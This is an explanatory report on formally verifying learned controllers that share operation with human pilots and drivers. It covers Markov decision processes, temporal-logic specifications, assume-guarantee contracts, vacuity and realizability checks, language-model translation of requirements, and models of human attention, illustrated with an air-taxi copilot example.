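# Formal verification of learned controllers that share operation with people

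## Learned controllers that share a task with a person

A learned controller is software that chooses a system's actions and gets at least some of its behaviour from training rather than hand-written rules. Many learned controllers work with a person, such as a driver supervising a car that steers itself or a pilot flying with an automated copilot. In shared operation, the controller and the person, called the human partner, both influence the same task under an agreed division of authority. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that every behaviour of a model of such a system meets a stated requirement.

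Engineers have verified digital circuits and program code in this way for decades, but trained controllers are harder to verify. Most are deep neural networks, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that these can behave unsafely under rare conditions that trials alone cannot rule out. A controller also influences which situations it meets next, so a series of decisions that each look acceptable can still end in a collision. Adding a person makes verification harder still, because nobody has a complete description of what a pilot or driver will do.

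### What sharing changes

Control can pass between the software and the driver, sometimes in under a second. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was on. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reported the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings that the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Even if someone had proved that the software never exceeds the speed limit, the proof would have remained valid without preventing the crash, because the driver was controlling the speed.

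Control can also fail to transfer when it should. A separate federal investigation, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas, began after crashes in fog and other poor visibility. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the system failed to alert drivers to take control in those crashes.

The person and the software can also misread each other. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, examines what happens when software replaces one of two airline pilots. It warns that the remaining pilot and the software may come to understand the aircraft differently. A pilot who trusts the automation too little keeps overriding it, and one who trusts it too much stops noticing hazards. The pilot and the software may also work from different editions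 of the same manual. Explanations from the software may not help much. In the 1978 crash of Air India flight 855, the pilot flying held to a wrong assessment although the crew tried to point out the error.

When something goes wrong, conventional aircraft automation disconnects and leaves the problem to the crew. Alves and colleagues doubt that this can continue with a single pilot, who may be busy fighting a cockpit fire. They cite Air France flight 447, lost in 2009 after ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. In such a case, software could offer to hold pitch and thrust constant, as the procedure for human pilots recommends, but nobody could certify that doing so is safe.

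Safety is therefore a property of the pilot and the system together. One rule in the same report is that at every moment either the pilot or the system must have accepted responsibility for flying. Inspecting the software alone can't establish this, because the rule also covers the pilot, but a monitor can check it in flight. Alves and colleagues think that only simulation, experiment and experience can show whether the pilot and the system can hold a productive dialogue.

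### The copilot example

The following sections use one worked example, an air taxi that makes short flights over a city with one pilot and an automated copilot. The example comes from a project by the Florida Institute of Technology and Collins Aerospace with NASA. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) described the first version in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* and flew it in a simulator with a model of the AW609, a civil tiltrotor aircraft.

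The copilot compares three estimates of position, from GPS, from lidar (laser ranging) and from an inertial unit that senses the aircraft's own motion. It counts a sensor as reliable if its position agrees, within a threshold, with that of at least one other. Between tall buildings GPS degrades. The copilot detects the disagreement, works out the position from the other two sensors, warns the pilot and recommends a replacement. The pilot agrees or disagrees, and if the pilot disagrees the aircraft goes on using GPS. (Two sensors that drifted together would both count as reliable, a weakness that no amount of good teamwork repairs.)

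In a second scenario, the pilot is the first to see the problem, a damaged vehicle on the landing pad, and calls off the landing. The copilot then repeats its warning about GPS and proposes a new landing site and route, giving its reasons. The pilot accepts the proposal or asks for alternatives. In both scenarios, the pilot keeps final authority.

Engineers wrote all the rules of the 2021 copilot by hand. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) adds learning to one narrow part of it. The copilot never warns about normal errors and always warns about severe ones, and it learns from the pilot's responses which errors in between deserve a warning. The pilot still makes the final decision in principle, but the copilot can now switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't respond for five seconds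 and the error lies within a safety threshold.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

The standard model for a controller that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, which are the situations the model distinguishes, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state and a reward, which is a number that scores the action in that state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

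Take a stripped-down copilot, with invented numbers. There are three states:

- *bad*: the aircraft is navigating by an unreliable sensor;
- *fixed*: the pilot has switched to a reliable one;
- *lost*: the aircraft has strayed from its route.

In *bad*, the copilot can warn the pilot or stay silent. The pilot switches sensors in that step with probability 0.9 if warned, and with probability 0.3 if left to spot the fault unaided. If the pilot does not switch, the aircraft strays with probability 0.2, and the next step begins in *bad* again with probability 0.8. The states *fixed* and *lost* are final.

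A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes, such as "always warn". Once a policy fixes every choice, only chance remains in the model, which is then called the induced Markov chain. Let x be the probability that the aircraft, starting in *bad*, ever strays. Under "always warn", it strays at once with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or returns to *bad* with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and faces the same odds again. So x = 0.02 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2 per cent. Under "always silent", x = 0.14 + 0.56x, so x is about 32 per cent.

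Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward. Suppose the designers deduct 1 point for each warning, because pilots dislike interruptions, and 3 points for straying. With γ close to 1, "always warn" then loses about 1.09 points for warnings and 0.07 for straying, 1.15 in all, while "always silent" loses 0.95. Perfect training would therefore produce the silent policy, and the aircraft would stray about one time in three. If the penalty for straying were 100 points instead, "always warn" would be much better, losing 3.3 points against 32. Alves and colleagues note more generally that an oversimplified objective can lead to hazardous behaviour even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Even a large penalty only discourages a behaviour without forbidding it, so a requirement has to be specified separately from the reward.

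### Specifications and model checking

A specification is a requirement written in a formal language so that a tool can decide whether a model meets it. Requirements about order and time are usually written in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. Its two most used operators are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). The formula □p means that p is true at every step of the run, and ◇p means that p is true at one or more steps. Many tools write □ and ◇ as G and F.

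Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with two traffic lights. If g₁ and g₂ stand for "light 1 is green" and "light 2 is green", then □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) requires that at least one light is not green at every step. The rule about responsibility for flying, □(pilot ∨ copilot), has the same form. Nesting the operators gives a response property, □(p ⟹ ◇q), which requires that whenever p happens, q eventually follows. For the copilot, p could be "the GPS error exceeds its limit" and q "the copilot marks GPS as unreliable". "Eventually" sets no deadline, however, so a copilot that marked the fault an hour later would satisfy the formula. An engineer who needs a response within five seconds has to include that limit in the formula.

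A system that includes people and sensors that can fail often cannot guarantee that a property always holds. The logic PCTL can instead express bounds on probabilities. The formula P≤0.05 [◇ lost] requires the probability of ever reaching *lost* to be at most 5 per cent. In the small model above, "always warn" meets this bound and "always silent" violates it.

Model checking algorithmically searches all behaviours of a model for one that breaks the specification. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. For example, if the two traffic lights start red and each can change at any time, the checker returns a two-step run in which light 1 turns green and then light 2 turns green. The engineer can see from this run that the lights need to coordinate. When the specification bounds the probability that the aircraft strays, a single run in which it strays does not refute the bound, so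 the counterexample has to be a set of runs whose probabilities together exceed it.

### Verification, validation and testing

Verification checks whether the model meets the specification, while validation checks whether the model and the specification are the right ones. In the small copilot example, "always warn" passes verification because the modelled pilot acts on nine warnings in ten. With a busier pilot who acts on half of them, the probability of straying rises to 17 per cent. The bound holds only if the pilot acts on at least roughly 79 warnings in 100. That threshold can be calculated, but finding out whether real pilots meet it requires observing them.

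Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that formal guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system, and the copilot project ran into this difference more than once. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the aircraft's dynamics out of the model, the checker returned a run in which the throttle reached its maximum while the altitude stayed at zero. The fault was in the model, not the copilot. A more dangerous mistake was a wrongly declared variable, which made properties pass that should have failed. The same university group, with colleagues at Penn State, later prepared three small models of human thinking for a checker. To make the models simple enough to check, they left out chance in memory retrieval and some forms of learning. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these omissions limit how far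 their results generalize.

Specifications themselves need validating, because their rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found two such rules in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids drivers to cross a double white line. A vehicle cannot obey both while passing a badly parked car on a narrow road.

Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on selected cases. It can exercise the real software and hardware, with a real person if need be, but it misses faults that appear only in cases nobody selected. If a system fails once in 1,000 flights on average, 1,000 independent test flights still have a 37 per cent chance of showing no failure. Faults in how components interact are especially easy to miss. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a path planner, a safety system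 that braked when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that turned the wheel more slowly at low speed. Each component made sense alone, but on a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier the car drifted off its path and braked. Braking slowed the steering further, and the car could end up stuck in the middle of an intersection.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues use "safety validation" to mean an automated search in simulation for failures, the most likely failure and the probability of failure. In this report, that counts as a form of testing.

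### From requirements to operation

The work on a shared controller falls into five steps, each of which depends on what the one before it produced.

1. *Requirements.* Engineers decide who does what and write it as specifications. For the copilot they drew on crew resource management, the teamwork training that airline crews receive, and wrote separate contracts for the pilot, the copilot and the team. This step hands on the specifications, together with every assumption they make about the person.
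2. *Models of the person and of contingencies.* The assumptions become a model of the human partner, with response times and error rates where data exist. Engineers add the contingencies, meaning departures from normal operation that the team must handle, such as a failed sensor, a lost link or a pilot who does not respond. The product is an environment, often an MDP, for both training and checking.
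3. *Training.* A learning method produces a policy in that environment, and the policy then has to stay fixed. A controller that goes on learning in service drifts away from the one that the engineers checked, and Alves and colleagues consider it infeasible, with current methods, to revalidate a whole vehicle after every small change.
4. *Checking.* Tools examine single decisions of the policy, or the closed loop, in which the controller and the vehicle affect each other's next step. Marzari and colleagues rate tools for single decisions as the more mature, while only the closed loop captures errors that build up over time. The outcome is a counterexample, a proof with the list of assumptions under which it holds, or no verdict where the problem is too large.
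5. *Run-time protection.* The assumptions on that list become conditions for a monitor to watch during operation. When one fails, another component can block the unsafe action, or a simpler controller can take over.

In practice the steps form a loop. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a method that derives a simplified model of the person, computes a control strategy from it, and then uses counterexamples from simulation to correct both. The copilot project followed a similar loop by hand. Of the nine errors that Bhattacharyya and colleagues list, five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation for the model checker, one in the copilot's requirements, and one in the model's assumptions about the pilot.

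## Writing requirements for the person, the machine and the team

Crew resource management (CRM) teaches airline pilots to share information, listen to each other and divide tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues derived the copilot's duties from two of its lessons. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. In a survey they cite, most pilots agreed that automation should follow CRM too.

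### From a duty to a formula

The copilot can detect an unreliable sensor, so under crew resource management (CRM) it has to tell the pilot and get a decision. Because the pilot has final authority, one safety requirement is that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable.

To turn this into a formula, an engineer replaces each phrase with something a tool can read. "The sensor in use" becomes a variable, *active*, which can be GPS, lidar or the inertial unit. "Disagrees" becomes one value of a variable called *response*. "Keeps" compares two moments, so the formula also needs the value of *active* one step earlier, prev(*active*):

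□(*response* = disagree ⟹ *active* = prev(*active*))

The formula shows that the English rule lets the copilot switch sensors without consent if the pilot doesn't answer. The rule "change sensors only if the pilot agrees" sounds the same in conversation, but it forbids switching when the pilot is silent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote this stricter rule into the copilot's contract.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, dealt with many such gaps in the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements in English and rewrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts sentences with fixed slots (for the condition, the responsible component, the timing and so on) and generates temporal logic from them. Splitting some requirements and removing duplicates left 117. One required the robot to "respond appropriately" if a garment could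 not be moved. In the formal version, the robot pauses immediately, then notifies the user and asks for input before it continues. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, so a proof that uses them is only as reliable as that expert's judgement.

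### Contracts for each member of the team

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what must be true of a component's outputs when its inputs meet stated assumptions. If every component has a contract, a tool can prove a property of the whole system from the contracts alone. Each component then needs a separate check against its own contract. This division suits learned controllers because the proof about the whole system remains valid after retraining if the new policy still meets the old contract. Contracts also allow analysis before the components exist. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) uses them to explore early designs for a spacecraft rendezvous and for an aircraft's thermal management.

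Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the air taxi in AADL, a standard language for the components of an embedded system and the connections between them. Their model contains the pilot, the copilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. An extension called AGREE attaches a contract to each component and uses a model checker to prove properties of the team. In simplified form, three promises govern the choice of position sensor:

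- *Recommending.* The copilot recommends the active sensor while it is reliable. Otherwise it recommends another reliable sensor, or none if there is none.
- *Switching.* The active sensor stays the same unless the copilot recommended a sensor at the previous step and the pilot now agrees that the active one is unreliable. In that case the recommended sensor becomes active.
- *Answering.* The pilot agrees or disagrees one step after the copilot reports a sensor as unreliable, and at no other time.

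The property to prove for the team is that an unreliable sensor is active only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor became unreliable in the current step, or no reliable sensor was available in the previous step.

Suppose GPS is active and unreliable, and that one step earlier it was also unreliable while another sensor was reliable. It remains to show that the pilot disagreed. At the earlier step, the copilot must have recommended a sensor other than GPS. Under the switching promise, the active sensor is now either the one that was active before or the one the copilot recommended, so GPS must have stayed active. Since there was a recommendation, GPS could stay active only if the pilot did not agree. The pilot must have answered, so the pilot disagreed.

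AGREE proved this property and eight others. Three of those eight, one for each sensor, state that the sensor is never the only reliable one. They hold because a reliable sensor must agree with another sensor, which then also counts as reliable.

For the learning version of the copilot, Ganeriwala and colleagues' contract requires only that the copilot treat a sensor as reliable when its error is in the normal range and as unreliable when the error is severe. For errors in between, their model leaves open how a pilot's answer changes the chance of a later warning. A proof that relies on this contract therefore holds whatever the copilot learns in that range, but it can't show that the copilot learns what the pilot prefers. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project proved each of its requirements for a version with learning.

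### "Requirements" on a person

Nobody can build a pilot to keep the promise to answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put "requirements" in quotation marks when they apply the word to the pilot, and they use the pilot's promises to record what they expect a person to do. In the proof about the team, these promises are assumptions. Without the promise to answer, the last step of the proof fails, because a silent pilot has neither agreed nor disagreed.

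An interface can enforce some of these assumptions. For example, the model assumes that the pilot calls off a landing only during the landing phase, so a display could grey out the command at all other times. It could also show the "agree" and "disagree" buttons only after a warning. The display then needs its own contract, because if it misjudged the phase of flight, it could disable the command when the pilot needed it.

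But an interface can only remove options, so it cannot make a pilot answer. To assume that the pilot will answer, designers need evidence from people, such as pilots in a simulator. Otherwise, they have to assume less. For example, the learning copilot's five-second rule lets it replace a sensor that has a severe error if the pilot stays silent, so the designers don't have to assume an answer in that case.

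### Requirements that cannot all be met

The team property has three exceptions for cases where the aircraft cannot avoid using an unreliable sensor without the copilot overriding the pilot's final authority. A simpler rule that the aircraft never uses an unreliable sensor would be impossible to meet in those cases. For example, if the pilot disagreed with a correct warning, the copilot would have to switch to meet the rule, but switching would violate the pilot's authority.

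A contract is realizable if some component could fulfil it. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) defines this to mean that, for every input the assumptions allow, there is an output that satisfies the guarantees and leaves the component able to do the same for the next input, and so on forever.

Conflicting requirements can make a proof succeed when it should fail, because anything follows from a contradiction. In one graduate class, six teams wrote requirements for the heating and display software of a microwave oven and used AGREE to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six teams' proofs succeeded, but only one team had written component requirements that could be implemented. Another team required the remaining cooking time to decrease while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled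 and nobody was pressing a button. These requirements conflict because both conditions can be true at once.

An early version of AGREE missed the conflict because its consistency check tested only whether the requirements could all hold in *some* situation, and they could, for example when the oven was off. Realizability is harder to check because it covers every situation that the assumptions allow. For example, suppose a counter may start at any whole number from zero up, must fall by one at each step and must never go below zero. It can pass a test of any fixed length if it starts high enough, but it cannot run forever. The exact algorithm of Gacek and colleagues never produces an answer for this example. Their faster version can wrongly reject a realizable contract, though they had not seen this in their case studies.

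When requirements conflict, a tool can look for the smallest set that cannot be met together. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives the example of an arbiter that must eventually grant every request but may grant nothing while a certain signal is off. If the signal stays off forever, the arbiter cannot meet both requirements. A common repair is to add an assumption that rules out this case, such as that the signal always comes back on. In a human-machine team, the added assumption will often be about the person. For example, the copilot's contract is easier to fulfil if it assumes that the pilot always answers at once, but this makes the pilot's job harder.

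### One takeover requirement in three logics

The choice of logic also affects what a requirement demands. Suppose that when a partly self-driving car asks the driver to take over, the driver must do so. In LTL this is:

□(*request* ⟹ ◇*driver in control*)

As before, "eventually" sets no deadline. A single run in which the driver never responds violates the formula, however unlikely that run is.

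PCTL can set a limit on the number of steps and allow for some failures:

P≥1 [□(*request* ⟹ P≥0.95 [◇≤10 *driver in control*])]

The requirement is that, whenever the car makes a request, the driver takes control within ten steps with probability at least 0.95. It suits a model in which the driver's reactions are random. The 0.95 applies to each request, so if the requirement is only just met, about five in every hundred requests could still get a late response or none.

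Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary over time, such as speed or force, and attaches time intervals to "always" and "eventually". With invented numbers, the requirement for an hour's drive could be:

□[0, 3600 s] (*request* ⟹ ◇[0, 8 s] *torque* ≥ 1.5)

After each request, the driver's turning force on the steering wheel must reach 1.5 newton metres within 8 seconds. STL can also measure the margin by which a run meets or misses a requirement. A peak force of 2.1 newton metres in those 8 seconds gives a margin of 0.6, and a peak of 1.2 gives −0.3. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses such a margin for a learned throttle controller in a simulated F-16. The airspeed had to stay within 5 per cent of its target for the last 10 seconds of each one-minute run. In normal conditions the margin averaged 0.044,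 or 4.4 percentage points, so the largest error in those 10 seconds averaged 0.6 per cent.

An STL formula of this kind does not limit how often drivers may fail. It also depends on the chosen signal, since steering input, for example, does not show that the driver is looking at the road.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

A car that never asks the driver to take over satisfies all three takeover formulas, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. In the Tesla crashes in fog, the system failed to alert the drivers. If it made no takeover request, those drives satisfied the takeover requirement even though they ended in crashes.

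Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change the result. To test the LTL formula above, an engineer can replace "◇*driver in control*" with "false". The new formula holds only if the car never makes a request, so if it passes too, the original passed vacuously. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces an efficient way of detecting this to Beer and colleagues in 2001 and describes the check as standard in commercial model checkers. The remedy is to add the missing requirement that the car must make a request within, say, a second of detecting poor visibility.

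Some formulas are vacuous, meaning that part of the formula adds nothing whatever the system does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the check for this problem to requirements with deadlines. Suppose that within 10 seconds a car must either exceed 100 km/h or be at most 10 seconds away from exceeding 80 km/h. The first option adds nothing, because a car that exceeds 100 km/h also exceeds 80 km/h, so whoever wrote the requirement probably meant something else.

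A subtler mistake appears in Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. One of their requirements allows manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. The language model GPT-5 mini translated it as follows, where ○ means "at the next step":

□((*automatic* ∧ ¬*EMCON* ∧ ¬*HERO*) ⟹ ○*override permitted*)

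This formula does not forbid an override during EMCON, because its left side is then false and the formula holds whether or not the software permits one. Software that always permits an override would therefore pass. Checking that the left side is sometimes true would not catch this, because it is true in normal operation. A full vacuity check would help, since for such software the formula still holds with both exceptions deleted. The correct translation must also forbid the override when either exception applies.

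### Translation by language models

Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 requirements to six language models, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. On the override requirement, the share was 17 per cent across all six models.

Newer models do better on short instructions. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) used a tool to check whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91 per cent right on instructions for a mobile robot and 97 per cent on commands for a mine rover, and GPT-6 Astra was one to three points behind. On a set of more deeply nested formulas, both models got only about 74 per cent right.

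Industrial requirements are often nested too, and much of their timing is implicit. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the older GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and it translated 49 (43.8 per cent) correctly. The model found 98.5 per cent of the elementary statements, so most of its errors came from combining them. Under one requirement, the navigation software "will be set" to one of four types of computation in a certain mode. GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula required a result as soon as the mode began. Accuracy rose to 88.4 per cent when the language model only broke each requirement into parts and fixed rules assembled the formula.

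Some requirements can't be translated into formal logic from their wording alone. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a condition that a spacecraft's rotation rates stay below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds. The flight software tracks this with a single counter, which a translator can know only from the interface documents. Their system, which uses a dictionary of such terms and a set of sentence templates, reached 85 per cent precision and 88 per cent recall on 79 requirements from real spacecraft.

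Translating English requirements into STL also requires arithmetic. A translator working in metric units has to convert "10,000 ft", "200 knots" and "within half an hour" to 3,048 metres, 102.89 metres per second and 1,800 seconds. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check 100 English examples from a test set full of such conversions. Claude Opus 4.7 got 53 per cent right, no better than the researchers' own much smaller model, which was trained for the task and equipped with calculation tools.

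A wrong translation usually looks like a proper formula. With the aids tested in *LTLGuard* (2026), 93 per cent of the formulas generated by the small model Mistral-7B were well formed, up from 10 per cent, but only 38.5 per cent had the right meaning. Even at 91 per cent accuracy, a set as large as the dressing robot's 117 requirements would contain about ten wrong formulas. Checks for vacuity and realizability will catch some of them. Newcomb and Ochoa advise engineers to inspect by hand any generated formula that contains an implication, as most of the formulas in this section do.

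## Modelling how the human partner behaves

A proof about the air taxi can use the pilot's contract to assume that the pilot responds one step after a warning. Calculating how often the aircraft strays from its route also requires a model of what the pilot does in each situation. Engineers can leave the pilot's choice open, give each option a fixed probability, or derive the choice from a model of attention, reasoning or recorded behaviour. Stronger assumptions about the person make a requirement easier to prove, but the proof then applies to fewer people.

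### Any behaviour allowed

The most cautious model lists the actions open to the person and allows them to choose any of these. It needs a complete list of actions and any limits on timing that the interface enforces, but no behavioural data. A guarantee proved on this model holds for every sequence of listed actions, including the most harmful one.

In the small copilot model with the states *bad*, *fixed* and *lost*, the pilot switched sensors after a warning with probability 0.9. If the model instead allows a pilot who never switches, the worst-case probability x of straying satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.8x, so x = 1. With such a pilot, the aircraft will stray sooner or later, whatever the copilot does. This result is useless as a forecast, but it shows that this copilot can't keep the aircraft on its route without some cooperation from the pilot. The learning copilot's five-second rule helps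 when the pilot is silent, but a pilot who always disagrees could still defeat it.

When chance also plays a part, the model is a stochastic game, which is an MDP in which some states belong to the controller and others to the person. Let V(s) be the probability of reaching the goal safely from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′), if the controller chooses in s,

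V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′), if the person chooses in s,

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. A tool sets V to 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equations repeatedly until the values settle. The value at the starting state is the probability of success that the controller can guarantee against every behaviour of the person. The rule that achieves it is the controller's strategy, the game theorist's word for a policy.

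Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, built such a game for a surveillance drone and its operator. The operator steers the camera, decides whether the drone must circle a waypoint again for a better picture, and can choose the next road at three checkpoints. An operator free to make any choice could send the drone round the same three waypoints forever, so no strategy could guarantee that it visits all six. To rule this out, the researchers added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. They expect this probability to be easier to measure than the operator's choices because it doesn't depend on a particular map.

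### Fixed probabilities

Feng and colleagues also built a version in which every operator choice has a fixed probability. This leaves only the drone's choices open, so the game becomes an ordinary MDP. The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In one setting, a picture is good with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and after ten camera tasks fatigue multiplies both probabilities by 0.7. Combining this operator model with a 63-state drone model gave about 60,000 states, which the model checker PRISM handles easily.

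For a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan averaged about 400 time units and 0.75 entries into a restricted zone. Avoiding the zones took at least 1,040 time units. When the operator was free to choose roads and never delegated, the guaranteed average rose to about 3,500. Most of that increase comes from assuming less about the operator.

The operator's numbers were invented to follow trends in human-factors studies, such as the decline in accuracy under stress, so the results demonstrate a method and don't describe any real operator. For real use, each probability would have to come from training logs, experiments or observation. Even then, the guarantee would be an average over the people in the data, and a probability bounded at 5 per cent for the average pilot could still be 20 per cent for some. One remedy is to model each operator separately. In another of the drone examples,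 the best plan used 8 units of fuel for an operator who always avoids restricted zones and 5 for one who flies through them.

Recordings of drivers also cast doubt on models that assume the driver acts only in response to a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partly automated cars on ordinary roads, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver went on following the lane or the car ahead. In 65.6 per cent of those with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. A model in which the driver acts only after the handover would miss these cases.

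The danger can also continue after the driver takes over. In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. All of these events would satisfy a requirement that defines success as "driver in control".

Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. A checker therefore needs the whole distribution of response times, not just the mean, to calculate how many drivers miss an eight-second deadline.

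### Hidden attention and fatigue

Some of this variation comes from states that nobody can observe directly. *When Context Dominates*, a 2026 study of takeover readiness, notes that drivers busy with other tasks can lose awareness of the situation and respond more slowly. It also cites evidence that alerts adapted to the driver's state improve takeovers.

Ignoring such a state can make a system look much safer than it is. Take an invented example in which a pilot is distracted with probability 0.2 and remains in the same state throughout. An attentive pilot answers an alert in each time window with probability 0.9, a distracted one with probability 0.3. The probability of no answer in two windows is

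0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.008 + 0.098 = 0.106.

If an engineer averages the two kinds of pilot first, the probability of silence in one window is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. This gives 0.22² = 0.048 for two windows, less than half the correct figure of 0.106. The averaged model treats the windows as independent, although a first silence is evidence of distraction. After one silent window, the probability that the pilot is distracted rises from 0.2 to 0.14/0.22, or 0.64, and the probability of a second silence is 0.48. The relative error grows with every repetition. For five windows, the averaged model gives a 0.05 per cent chance of no answer, while the correct figure is 3.4 per cent. A designer who relied on the average would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of repeating the alert.

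The distracted share is uncertain. If it lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the probability of two silent windows lies between 0.058 and 0.202. The averaged model still underestimates this probability when given the same range. Its probability of silence runs from 0.16 to 0.34 for one window and from 0.026 to 0.116 for two, so even its most pessimistic value is far below 0.202.

A model with hidden states is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The controller sees only observations, such as answers and eye movements, and must choose its actions based on the history of those observations. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, start from the known result that no algorithm can decide in general whether a controller exists that keeps a POMDP safe with more than a given probability. Checking a given finite-memory controller is much easier, because the controller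 and the POMDP together form an ordinary Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse in time polynomial in the sizes of the two. In their method, a sampling-based planner suggests actions, a learning algorithm turns the suggestions into a finite controller, and the model checker either accepts the controller or returns counterexamples for the algorithm to learn from.

### An attention monitor for drivers

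In practice, a car has to estimate attention with a classifier, which makes mistakes. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) included those mistakes in the model. Its method, DeepDECS, produced a controller for a car that drives itself under certain conditions and can ask the driver to take over. A neural network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movement, heart rate, skin response and data about the car. The controller then chooses one of the eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts.

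The data came from a study of people in a driving simulator. The researchers used 60 per cent to train the network, 15 per cent to calibrate and validate it, and the remaining 25 per cent to measure how often it confused one class with another. These error rates went into a Markov chain that represents both the driver's true state and the network's prediction. Two quick checks identify the more reliable predictions by testing whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8 and whether small changes to the input would alter the prediction. The controller can therefore respond differently to the same prediction depending on which checks that prediction passed.

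Over a 45-minute drive, the expected total risk had to stay within 100 and the expected nuisance from alerts within 6,000, on the model's own scales. A baseline that assumed the network was always correct produced no controller that met both limits, and its predictions differed from how its controllers would perform. The confidence check brought the results much closer to those for a perfect classifier, and adding the second check improved them only marginally. The search for controllers took five hours on five processors. In operation, the two checks together took about 110 milliseconds per answer, while the UN regulation that inspired the example allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

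The guarantee covers expected totals for drivers like those in the test data. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the controllers may break the limits if those data don't represent real operation. They evaluated the system only in simulation.

An earlier design showed how quickly the need for data grows. In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021), the controller could also change the car's speed. Three levels of attention, two alerts and two speeds gave about 10¹⁴ candidate controllers. The model also needed the rate at which drivers move from each attention level to every other, for every combination of alerts and speed. Even this small case required 48 rates, which the researchers expected to be much harder to determine than the timing of the software.

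The same idea applies beyond driving. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) describes a dressing robot with four linked probabilistic models. One gives the probability that a monitor recognizes the user's state using either a fast classifier or a slower, more accurate one.

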